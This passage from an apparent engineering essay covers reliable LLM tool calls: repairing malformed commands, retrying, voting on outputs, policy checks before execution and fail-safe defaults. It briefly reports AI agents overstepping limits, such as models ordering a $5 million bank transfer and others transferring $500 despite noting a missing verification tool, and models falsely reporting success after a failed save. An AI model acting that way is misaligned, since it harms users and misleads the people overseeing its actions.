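Mistral-7B would then have failed on about 39% of first attempts, but Das and colleagues say that smaller models produced malformed output only occasionally. More likely, a few difficult instructions failed every time. This fits the researchers' finding that small models returned incomplete JSON for complex instructions. Retrying with the same prompt relies on chance because, unlike an error message, it gives the model no new information.

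The limit on attempts matters partly because each attempt makes the user wait. GPT-3.5 took about 1 second per command in these tests and GPT-5 about 12, so two more attempts with GPT-5 would add about 24 seconds. Das and colleagues also point out that unlimited attempts could hide how badly a model performs. They chose three as a compromise and did not test other limits.

Asking again is also riskier after a timeout than after a parsing error, because a command that timed out may already have run, while a malformed one never reached the executor. Al-Safi and colleagues warn that timeouts can lead to duplicate actions. Setting the nursery to 19 degrees twice does no harm, but turning it up by 2 degrees twice raises the setting by 4.

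### Repair software that learns from failures

Developers can automate some of the work of finding repair rules. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a program from Airbnb that improves an assistant without retraining its model. In each round, a model sorts the assistant's failed tasks by cause and assigns each cause a fix in the prompt, in the software between the assistant's model and its tools, or in both. PRISM then tests the changes and keeps the best ones.

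The software between the model and its tools may do three things:

- correct a malformed input without telling the model
- block a call and return an error, so that the model can try again
- block a call until the model has done something else first, such as looking up an order.

The researchers tested PRISM on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, and on simulated customer service for a shop. GPT-5.4-mini did the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the changes. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on tasks that were not used in PRISM's search.

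| What could change | Function calling | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, prompt only | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Best other method, prompt only | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| PRISM, prompt and the three kinds of repair | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| PRISM, prompt and unrestricted software changes | 6.5 | 4.7 |

On function calling, repair software raised the assistant's score by 14.2 points, from 51.0% to about 65%. Comparing this gain with that of PRISM's own prompt-only version slightly overstates the benefit of repair software, because another method gained 7.4 points from prompts alone. The gain from repair software was still almost twice as large as that method's.

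Many of the function-calling repairs were as simple as those for the heating command. In one, the model named an input `expression` when the function expected `math_expression`, and the software renamed it. Others converted a value to the right type or unpacked JSON that the model had wrapped in an extra layer. Software corrects these mistakes every time, while a model told to avoid them may still make them.

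In the shop, the model sometimes tried to change an item in an order that didn't contain it. The original system returned an error that didn't identify the problem, and the model often repeated the call. PRISM's software kept a record of which items belonged to which order, so it blocked the call and showed the model which order the item was in. The software could not safely have corrected the call itself, because either the item or the order number might have been wrong.

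The last row of the table shows that when PRISM could make any change to the software, the gain fell by more than half on both tests. Another method with unrestricted changes made the shop assistant 13.5 points worse in its worst set of runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such changes can alter what a tool call means, and they recommend reviewing and testing any repair software before using it.

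PRISM also doesn't help every model. With GPT-5 nano in place of GPT-5.4-mini, its changes lowered the function-calling score by 12.8 points on average. Its repairs are specific to the tools, too. The rules for the shop and the function-calling test shared no tool names, so a heating assistant would need rules based on its own failures. For customer service at a simulated phone company, PRISM found no useful repairs and improved only the prompt, because the model wrote good commands but misjudged when to transfer a customer to someone else.

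### Checking first and repairing afterwards

Zhe, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*, combine strict checks, fixed rules and asking again in a system called RETO. It handles each call as follows:

1. A schema check looks for missing fields, wrong types and values that aren't allowed. It drops any field that the schema doesn't contain.
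2. If the call passes, the software runs it.
3. If the call fails the check, or the tool returns an error, the software first tries cheap fixed edits, such as removing an unexpected field.
4. If those don't work, it sends a model the schema, the old inputs and the error message, and asks for new inputs.
5. Every repaired call has to pass the schema check before it runs.
6. After five repairs in one task, the software only logs further errors.

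Zhe and colleagues tested RETO on StableToolBench, a set of tasks that use a large collection of online services. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with no special training in tool use, completed 49.5% of the tasks with RETO and at most 12.2% with two older methods. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0% to 17.1%. GPT-4o judged which tasks the models had completed.

Repair accounts for only part of this. RETO also sorts the tools into stages and shows the model only those for the current stage, which makes it harder to choose the wrong one. Success rates fell noticeably on the three groups of tasks where the researchers removed the repair step, and also when they removed the stages. The results support combining repair with stages more than they support repair alone.

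The repair that Zhe and colleagues give as an example of success was a wrong guess. A user asked for comedy films from 2000 to 2019. The model called a film service with the year `2000-2019`, and the service returned a message that a year should have four digits. The repair changed the year to `2000`, and the service returned four films, which covered only one of the twenty years the user had asked for. The model should have called the service once for each year or told the user about the one-year limit.

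RETO's repair prompt makes such a mistake likely because it contains the schema, the old inputs and the error message, but not the user's request. The model can find inputs that the service will accept, but has little way of knowing whether they are what the user wanted. RETO then writes its final answer from a summary of each tool's name and result, so the reply could easily present films from 2000 as films from the whole period.

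The same would happen in the heating example if the user asked for "18 to 20 degrees" and the model wrote `"temperature": "18-20"`. A repair that keeps only the first number would set the nursery to 18, and because the resulting command would be valid, the log would record a successful repair.

### The case against leniency

The main objection to lenient software is that it can replace a visible failure with a hidden one, as the film example shows. Dropping unknown fields, as RETO's schema check does, has the same effect. For example, a heating command can lose its `until` time.

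Leniency can also hide problems from the developer. If a parser quietly fixes every misnamed field, nobody may notice that a new version of the model misnames fields far more often. When several programs handle a command in turn, each may reinterpret it without recording the change.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this last problem occurs. They collected 47,828 commands that two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, sent to the command line on Windows computers. The commands came from six developers at one company over 11 weeks. A command passes through several programs before it runs, and each can interpret the text by its own rules. The researchers replayed the commands through the same programs, but replaced the last one with a program that only reported what it received.

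Claude Code sent 7,491 commands that the path might change because they contained blocks of code, double backslashes or at least 1,000 characters, and 12.0% of these arrived changed. Across all 47,828 commands from both assistants, about 2.5% changed.

One program turned double backslashes into single ones, and very long commands were cut short. On another path, quotation marks disappeared, so `console.log("test")` became `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable instead of the word "test". Although none of these changes was a deliberate repair, they have the same effect as a bad one, because the executor runs something the model didn't write.

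Of the 663 commands that ran with changed backslashes, 80.7% produced no error message, so often nobody could have noticed the change. Commands that were missing their ends failed with an error.

The rate depends heavily on the setting. Claude Code changed no commands on Linux. In Windows sessions from two developers outside the company, 7 of 657 similar commands changed (about 1%). A heating command with a room and a number contains little that could change in this way, but a display message might contain quotation marks or line breaks.

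The study also shows a weakness in asking the model again. Of 426 commands that failed with a syntax error, the model had written 306 (72%) correctly and the software had then damaged them. The error message still pointed to a fault in the command, so the model tried to fix something that wasn't broken. It eventually succeeded in 162 of the 306 cases, after 2 to 8 steps.

In a separate test, 13 models each had to save work with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote the right command, but the software, which they didn't control, removed the quotation marks. The intended message was saved in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the model wrongly reported success. On another set of tasks, even showing two older Qwen models the command as sent and as received made no significant difference.

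An application should check whether the model's original text was valid before asking the model to correct it. If it was, a later step damaged the text and will probably damage a second attempt in the same way.

Yang and colleagues' solution, INTACT, carries a command's original text past the program that would change it, for example by putting the text in a file, so it doesn't have to guess what a damaged command meant. If INTACT can't deliver a command exactly as written, it refuses to run it and returns the reason to the model. INTACT fixed 79.2% of the benchmark failures in which the software had changed a command. Of 30 faults that the researchers introduced on purpose, it fixed 17 and refused the other 13, while a cruder method, adding quotation marks around every input, fixed only 3.

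### Repairs with one possible reading

Software that only passes a command on should deliver it as written or refuse, because it has a valid command to deliver. A parser that receives a malformed command can't deliver it as written, but it can follow the same principle by changing the command's form and not its content.

That gives a test for whether a repair is safe. List every command that fits the schema, keeps every value the model wrote and adds none of its own. The repair may change the name of a field or an action only if a single name in the schema could replace it. Then count the commands on the list:

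```text
exactly one command    →  repair it
more than one command  →  ask the model or the user
no command             →  ask again or refuse, and tell the user
```

Applied to the heating assistant, the test separates repairs that look alike:

| Broken output | Possible readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `"room": "nursery"` and no target | The nursery is the target | Rename the field |
| `"temperature": "19"` | 19 | Convert to a number |
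| Missing final bracket, all fields complete | The same command | Add the bracket |
| `"temperature": "19,5"` | 19.5 or 195 | Ask the model again |
| `"temperature": "18-20"` | None that keeps both numbers | Ask the user which to use |
| `"until": "07:00"` and no such field | None that keeps the end time | Refuse and explain |

The repairs to all four faults in the original broken command pass the test, as long as the sentence before the JSON sets no condition. Renaming `expression` to `math_expression` also passes. Changing `2000-2019` to `2000` fails because it drops 2019. PRISM's response to an item in the wrong order is also consistent with the test, because there were two possible corrections and it returned an error instead of choosing one.

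The number of ways to read a malformed command depends on the schema. Renaming `room` to `target` is safe when `target` is the only field it could mean. If the developer later adds a `zone` field for groups of rooms, `room` could mean either one, and the rename becomes a guess. Repair rules therefore need new tests whenever the schema changes.

The test also doesn't show whether the model understood the user. If the user asked for the nursery and the model wrote `"room": "kitchen"`, the repair will produce a valid command for the kitchen, and only a check on meaning can stop it. A model that is asked to correct a command should therefore be given the user's request as well as the error message.

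The log should keep the model's original text next to each repaired command, with the name of the rule that changed it. A rule that runs many times a day points to a fault in the prompt or a confusing field name. In the heating example, the simplest fix may be to rename the schema field to `room`.

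## Discarding doubtful outputs and voting on the rest

Repairing a malformed command makes sense only if its content is right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that it often isn't. In their early experiments, a model that broke the required format had often become confused earlier in the same output. They therefore treat a malformed output as evidence of faulty reasoning, discard it and ask the model again. They call this *red-flagging* and do the same with outputs that run too long. The remaining outputs go to a vote.

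### One call per move

Their system, MAKER, gives every step of a long task its own model call. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to go from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, with no disk ever resting on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. The software writes a prompt with the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
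2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the output if it exceeds 750 tokens or fails the format check, and asks again.
4. Any other output counts as one vote for exactly that move and that position.
5. Sampling continues until one answer has three more votes than any other.
6. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, finished the puzzle without an error. Its error rate on a single move was about 0.22%, so without voting it would have made about 2,300 mistakes, any one of which would have spoiled the solution.

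### The mathematics of the vote

Let p be the chance that one output is right, and k the lead that an answer needs to win. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Then:

```text
P(right answer wins a step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

P(no error in s steps)      = P(right answer wins a step)^s
```

The k-th power comes from comparing each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead to its mirror image, in which every vote is flipped. The flipped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead and is ((1 − p) / p)^k times as likely as the original, so that ratio is the odds of a wrong result.

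For p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p) / p is 1/99, so each extra vote of required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead (k) | Wrong result on one step | No error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The average number of votes per step is about k / (2p − 1), so going from 36% to 99% takes one more call per step. If a share v of the outputs passes red-flagging, the average number of calls per step rises to about k / (v(2p − 1)).

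Voting is affordable only when each call covers few moves. If each call had to produce m moves, two correct outputs would have to agree on all of them, and the cost would grow roughly as 1 / p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a sample of moves and projected what a 95% chance of a perfect solution would cost. The table gives five of their projections.

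| Model | Errors per move | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, this comes to a third of a cent per move. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have been even cheaper, but the researchers found OpenAI's service more reliable than the one that hosted it.

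### What discarding contributed

Red-flagging hardly changed the average error rate. About 10% of outputs longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones, but the long outputs were so rare that removing them would not have lowered the vote lead required to accept an answer.

Discarding doubtful outputs mainly reduced repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were far more when the software accepted long outputs, and the most when it used a parser that repaired common format errors. A stricter parser that discarded malformed outputs lowered the number.

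In one discarded output, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It found three legal moves when the rules allowed only one, and kept going over the same reasoning until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. Any move recovered from that text would have been unreliable.

However, the comparison of the two parsers doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the stricter parser also checks that the new position contains every disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, and the repairing parser doesn't. Some of the repeated errors may have disappeared because this check caught a missing disk in a correctly formatted answer.

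Evidence from elsewhere suggests that whether to discard a malformed output depends on the kind of format error. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that, of the answers its parser could not read, 47% contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological, such as one character repeated endlessly. Those are good reasons to discard an output. The failures were milder in *Pramana* (2026), which trained models to reason in a fixed sequence of sections. The models left out a section or used a label that was almost right, and did so no more often on hard problems than on easy ones. But there were only six failures, so this is weak evidence.

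A heating command that uses `room` instead of `target` looks more like the second kind. If the model makes that mistake every time, discarding is also useless, because v in the cost formula is close to zero and the software keeps throwing away the same good command. A fixed renaming rule is better. Discarding suits outputs that ramble, contradict themselves or break off, as long as another call is cheap.

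Neither approach addresses valid but wrong answers, which usually account for most errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long sequences of simple steps, tracked format failures separately and found they were not the main source of error.

### Errors that repeat

Voting removes only mistakes that vary from one sample to the next. If the model is more often wrong than right on a particular input, more votes make a wrong result more likely. With p = 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 40% chance with a single output, 23% with a required lead of three and 12% with a lead of five.

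Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would have contained about 22 mistakes. If a failed move had even a one-in-five chance of failing again, we would expect four or five repeats. The check rules out errors that repeat that often across moves in general, but a million moves could still include a handful that fail repeatedly.

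In the full run, move 10,241 took 18 votes because the model kept misreading which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The wrong outputs had the same move but represented the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. The right answer won, and that split probably helped.

That puzzle was a favourable choice in this respect. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places along a line. The prompt again contained the full strategy. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. The table shows how often it solved the whole puzzle.

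| Pieces per side | One call per move | With voting (lead of 3) | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Their alternative, LEAD, has the model work out eight moves in a row instead of one when several samples disagree about a move. The model does this from the current position and again from the one before it. The software then chooses the disputed move by a vote among these longer outputs. A mistake that is invisible in one move can become obvious a few moves later. At 13 pieces per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 0.46 million for single calls.

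Pushkin and Abbé did not include red-flagging in their voting condition, and say it is unclear how well it would detect such systematic errors. It might have done fairly well on this puzzle, because on the hardest moves o4-mini mostly dropped one piece from a long row of identical ones and returned a board that was too short. Software can detect this by counting the cells, much as MAKER's strict parser counts the disks.

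They also found that different models failed on largely different moves. A vote among several models should therefore correct repeated errors better than a vote among copies of one model.

On hard questions, repeated errors can be the norm. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond many times. Majority voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points to a likely reason: a single plausible wrong option can receive nearly all of a model's wrong votes. In that case, MAKER's worst-case assumption of one rival is close to the truth, but its assumption of a high p on every step fails.

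### Testing whether votes will help

A developer can find out without running a large vote. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves a test that needs only two calls for each of a set of requests with known answers. A majority vote among three is certain to improve accuracy if:

```text
share of requests with exactly one right output
    > 2 × share of requests with both outputs wrong
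```

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 heating requests. Both commands are right for 940 of them, one is right for 45, and both are wrong for 15. Since 45 is more than twice 15, voting will help, and Liu's bounds put the accuracy of three votes between 96.7% and 98.4%, up from 96.25% for a single call. If only 20 requests had one right command and 40 had none, the test would not guarantee that voting helps. These figures ignore sampling error, which Liu's full method accounts for.

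The proof assumes that the calls are independent once the request is fixed. It also shows that taking three votes can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. In one of Liu's experiments, Qwen2.5 7B disagreed with itself on about 0.6% of yes-or-no questions, so voting could barely improve its accuracy. Making a model's output more random gives voting more room to improve accuracy, but makes each single call less accurate.

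### Voting on a command

In the Towers of Hanoi, the prompt stated how to choose each move, so the model only had to follow instructions. "Set the nursery to 19" is just as explicit, but a request for a week's heating schedule leaves the model to decide what the steps are, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives an example from tax, where a wrong classification can bias the later reasoning about country, rate and exemptions. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, names planning as the next problem to solve. In an early experiment, Meyerson and colleagues did let GPT-4.1 mini choose its own steps for multiplication and vote on them. It got a perfect score on five-digit numbers, but multiplication, like each move in the Towers of Hanoi, has a single right answer.

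Many commands also have only one right answer. Three samples for a command about the nursery should all name the same room and temperature, and software can compare them after parsing so that field order doesn't split the vote. For "make it cosy", samples of 20, 21 and 22 degrees could all be reasonable, and MAKER's rule doesn't limit how many samples are drawn before one answer wins. An application needs a maximum number of samples, after which it asks the user.

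Separate calls have an advantage in voting because replies never match word for word. If one call writes both a reply and a command, every vote also generates a new reply, and the application must keep one from a sample with the winning command. With separate calls, the application repeats only the command call, and another call can write one reply afterwards.

The weakest premise of voting is that errors are independent. All the samples come from the same prompt, so they share its faults. If the device list labels the nursery "bedroom 2", every vote may go to the wrong room. For a model that gets 98% of commands right, requiring a lead of two votes would cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.04% if errors were independent, with an average of 2.1 calls per command. But if the model gets the same 1% of commands wrong every time, the error rate stays at or above 1% however many votes the application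 collects.

Agreement between runs may be more useful for deciding whether to act. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran models on multi-step tasks several times. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38 to 46% of the questions unanswered. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, however, agreement did not predict which answers were right, though one of its two models was barely better than guessing. A heating assistant that required agreement would probably refuse far fewer simple commands than the 38 to 46% above suggests, and could ask the user about those it refused.

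MAKER could sample a move any number of times because no disk moved until the vote was over. An application that votes on commands must likewise hold back every sample and send only the winner to the executor. Otherwise, a request to turn the heating up by 2 degrees would take effect once for every vote cast. When one command depends on the result of another, the application should vote on the first, run it once and then sample the second.

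The user also has to wait for the vote. Running the calls in parallel limits the delay to that of the slowest sample, but a disagreement adds another round. To save calls, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, used signals from a small model's first answer to decide whether to hold a vote. This skipped 45 to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The estimate is imprecise, and even with voting the models were right only 15 to 36% of the time, so the method still needs testing on commands that a model usually gets right.

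## Preventing a bad command from becoming an action

A perfect parser would still accept a command to set the heating to 90, because the action exists and 90 is a number, as the schema requires. But the speech software may have misheard 19 as 90, and voting on the command can't fix that error.

A single wrong value can fit the schema and still lead to a wrong final answer. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave seven models tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In each model's first tool call, the test software replaced one value with another valid one, such as Manchester for London. This raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among runs in which every call passed the schema check, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the odd result and repeat the call with the right value.

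### Checks before the executor

Ordinary software can compare each parsed command with a policy that the developer has written. For the heating assistant, part of it might be:

```json
{
  "set_temperature": {
    "limits": {"nursery": [16, 22], "living_room": [12, 25]},
    "refuse_if": ["window_open"],
    "confirm": false
  },
  "delete_schedule": {
    "confirm": true
  }
}
```

The software refuses any action that isn't in the policy. If the house also has an `unlock_door` function, the developer leaves it out of the policy, so nothing the heating model writes can unlock the door.

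The limits stop a command to set the temperature to 90. The software should refuse the command and ask what the user meant, not change 90 to 22, the nearest allowed value, because nobody asked for 22 either. Building the limits into constrained decoding can also produce a value nobody asked for, and it hides the mistake. The limits also have to apply to the resulting temperature, because five requests for 2 degrees more are harmless individually but together take a room from 19 to 29.

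Without such limits, safety can depend on luck. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in simulated workplaces, including some the models should have refused. Three models ordered a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

Some commands are acceptable only at certain times. *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) describes an assistant for factory workers who teach a robot arm by demonstration. One model call names the command the worker seems to want. Ordinary software then checks it against a diagram of allowed steps, so the worker can't start a demonstration before starting a series. Where necessary, a vision model also checks that the parts are in place. The software should check the state immediately before it acts, because the state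 may have changed while the model was writing, for example if someone opened a window.

A simulator can find problems that are hard to write down as rules. Karuka and Nguyen (2026), in *In-process large language model requesting through knowledge graphs*, ran movement commands on a virtual 3D printer that detects collisions. The language model correctly translated all 15 test commands, but these were well-formed, like "Move X 25 mm", and within the printer's range. The simulator also classified all 11 collision tests correctly, including ones with a camera and a scraper in the way. Karuka and Nguyen leave for future work the step of checking commands before they are sent to the real printer. Such a check would still miss obstacles that aren't in the simulation, such as a scraper someone left on the real printer.

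None of this stops a command that heats the kitchen to 19 when the user said nursery. Gurram suggests comparing the values in a call with those in the user's request. In a replay of recorded runs, such a check distinguished altered calls from unaltered ones, though partly because of how the experiment had altered them. A heating assistant would need a list of synonyms, or it would reject a command for the nursery when the user said "the baby's room".

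The software should require the user's explicit confirmation before any action they can't undo, because the model can't be relied on to request it when needed. Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks where acting would change something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information, so higher stakes didn't make them hold back more often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote that a required verification tool was missing, then transferred $500 anyway.

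The software should write the confirmation question from the parsed command, for example "Delete the heating schedule for the whole house?" If the reply instance writes the question, the user may agree to something different from what will run. Asking before every small change is also risky, because people may start agreeing without reading.

Giving each command an ID protects against duplicates. The executor records the IDs it has handled, and if one arrives again after a timeout, the executor returns the first result without acting again. A retry has to resend the stored command with its original ID, because a new model call would produce what looks like a new command. If the user asks twice for 2 degrees more, the two requests have different IDs, so the temperature goes up by 4 degrees. The software can also convert "up 2" to a command that is safe to repeat, such as "set to 21", before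 sending it.

When one request leads to several commands, the software should check all of them before running any. Seven of the models Liu and colleagues tested cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. If software had held the cancellation until it had a valid booking command, the traveller would have kept the original seat. A valid booking command could still fail when it runs, so the safest order is to book the new flight before cancelling the old one.

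All-or-nothing execution can be too strict. Someone who asks for 19 degrees in the nursery and 21 in an attic with no heater probably still wants the nursery at 19. The assistant can explain the problem and offer to set just the nursery.

### Leaving room for "no command"

These checks act on a command the model has already written, but often the model shouldn't write one at all. "No command" therefore has to be a valid output, or even a user's "thank you" could trigger an action.

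The driving assistant in Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), *ELI*, has such an output. It carries messages between a driver and an automated car, and 28 people tried it in a simulator. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, turns what the driver says into one of three kinds of JSON object:

- a manoeuvre, such as a lane change
- a report of something the driver has seen
- an out-of-domain signal, for music, chat and anything else unrelated to driving.

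The schema allows only one of the three at a time. If the JSON is missing or malformed, the software treats it as out-of-domain, so a broken output has the same harmless result as a conversation with a passenger. The log should still record broken outputs separately from out-of-domain speech, because a lost request to change lanes is a fault the developer needs to fix.

Garcia and colleagues include `no_action` among their robot's six commands, mainly for when the worker asks a question. A heating assistant could use several such outputs, such as "nothing to do", "unclear" and "not possible", because each needs a different reply.

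Models don't always use the option. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* showed that even strong models sometimes call irrelevant tools, and *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites research showing that models are more likely to call a tool that resembles the request.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks to test both kinds of mistake. In each pair, the model should act on one task but refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. A model that always acted or always refused would get no pairs fully right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

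The models were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool, getting both halves right in 67% of those pairs. They did so in 33% of the pairs where the request contradicted itself and 28% of those where the evidence conflicted. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but better models may not solve the problem by themselves. From one generation to the next, the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back.

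Training a small model to write commands can also make it worse at declining requests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that one small model declined 213 of 240 requests for which it had no relevant tool. After training on a filtered set of examples, it declined only 180. The filter was meant to remove examples that taught the model to refuse valid requests, but it also removed examples that taught it to decline properly. Adding examples in which a tool was missing didn't help. The training data for a separate command model should therefore include ordinary questions and remarks that need no command.

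Developers who run their own models may be able to detect likely bad tool calls from the models' internal states. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple classifier could usually determine from a model's internal state whether the model needed a tool, even when it went on to call one unnecessarily. A method based on this cut tool calls by 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.7%. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses internal states to judge whether any available tool fits the request. It combines this with the model's uncertainty about its output, which alone missed many bad calls, and withholds doubtful calls before they run.

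### Prompt rules tested on a robotic hand

*Toward Shape Memory Alloy Actuation in Exoskeletons* (Kopowski, Osińska and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a system relies on its prompt to make the model refuse bad commands. The researchers want a language model to interpret spoken or typed requests for an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. Their experiment used a robotic hand with five motors, which nobody wore.

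A small model on a laptop, Gemma 4 E4B, turned each request into pairs of motor numbers and angles. For "close hand", it returned:

```text
2:60,3:60,9:60,10:60,11:60
```

The prompt listed the motor for each finger, limited angles to 0–180 degrees and told the model not to write explanations. The researchers then gave the model 60 requests. It was supposed to carry out 27 and refuse the other 33, which were ambiguous, invalid, contradictory, unsupported or unrelated to movement.

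| What the researchers counted | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supported requests with exactly the right target | 25 of 27 | 92.6% |
| Supported requests where the hand moved as expected | 23 of 27 | 85.2% |
| Other requests correctly refused | 17 of 33 | 51.5% |
| Right target or correct refusal, all requests | 42 of 60 | 70.0% |

The model was good at writing commands but refused only about half of the requests it should have. It handled unrelated questions and remarks better than ambiguous or contradictory requests. When a request was half valid, the hand sometimes carried out only the valid half. For example, if someone asked it to bend the index finger and a finger that doesn't exist, it might bend just the index finger.

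Kopowski and colleagues conclude that prompt rules can reduce invalid responses but are not a deterministic safeguard, one that works the same way every time. Before such a system controls anything that touches a person, they want the parser to reject a whole command if any part breaks a rule. The checks they list cover allowed motors, angle ranges, the number of commands, contradictions, timeouts and the motors' physical limits.

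A parser can apply that rule only to what the model writes. If the model leaves out the finger that doesn't exist, the parser receives a valid command for the index finger and has no reason to reject it. The output therefore needs a place for the parts of the request that the model can't carry out, such as an `unsupported` list. The parser can then refuse the whole command whenever the list isn't empty. This only reduces the problem, because the model may still leave the list empty when it shouldn't.

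The 51.5% figure is based on only 33 requests, so the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. The researchers ran each request once, with one model and one prompt, at a setting that makes the output vary between runs. They also don't mention giving the model a fixed output for refusals, and if it had none, adding one might help. A stronger model would probably refuse more often, but the case for software checks doesn't depend on the exact rate.

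The model took 25 seconds on average to respond, and 153 seconds at most. In that time the wearer of a real exoskeleton could have moved or changed their mind, which is another reason to check the current state just before acting.

### Choosing a fail-safe default

After the model or the software refuses a command, the system still has to choose what to do. It usually sends nothing, keeps following the last valid command, or asks the user, but any of these can be the wrong choice.

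| Default | Where it works | Where it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A single change, such as a new thermostat setting | A robot arm is moving and the garbled request was "stop" |
| Hold the last valid command | A machine that needs constant instructions | The last command was to heat at full power, and the room is now too hot |
| Ask the user | An unclear request with time to answer | The owner is away and the pipes are about to freeze |

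For a thermostat, doing nothing has the same effect as holding the last command, because the device keeps its setting. The two differ for a machine that needs a steady stream of instructions. *A cognitive synergetic hierarchical framework for UAV swarm combat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drones whose flight controller acts 50 times a second, while a language model updates the plan about 5 times a second. If the model's output is invalid or outside the allowed range, the parser rejects it and the drone continues with the previous plan, which could be safer than sending the controller nothing.

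A held command needs an expiry time, though. Wang and colleagues estimate that at close range the situation can change within about 1.6 seconds. After that, a drone still following its old plan may be responding to something that is no longer there. When the command expires, the system needs a safe state to move to, such as hovering for a drone or, for a heating system, a minimum temperature that protects the pipes.

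Stopping should not depend on the language model. Ordinary software handles emergency stops in both the robot-arm system of Fei and colleagues and the driving assistant described by Vasquez and colleagues. In the driving assistant, this software matches speech against a fixed list of phrases in English and Spanish. The speech software still has to recognize the phrase correctly.

A system that asks the user also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. When the car in that system wants to cross a junction, it first works out whether crossing is safe and then tells the driver. The car stops at the line if the driver objects, but if the driver says nothing before time runs out, it treats the silence as agreement and drives on. This is reasonable for a plan the car's software has already checked, but it would be a bad rule for deleting a heating schedule.

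Two sensible defaults can also cause an unwanted action when combined. Suppose the driver says "not yet" and the model returns malformed JSON. The software treats the message as out-of-domain, as if the driver had been talking to a passenger. Unless unclassified speech also stops the timer, the car will cross as if the driver had said nothing. Developers should test the default for a broken output together with the default for no answer.

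### Telling the user what really happened

Splitting the reply from the command adds a new way to mislead the user. Suppose the command instance writes 90 for the nursery and the limit check rejects it. If the reply instance receives only the user's request, it may write, "The nursery is now set to 90," even though the setting didn't change.

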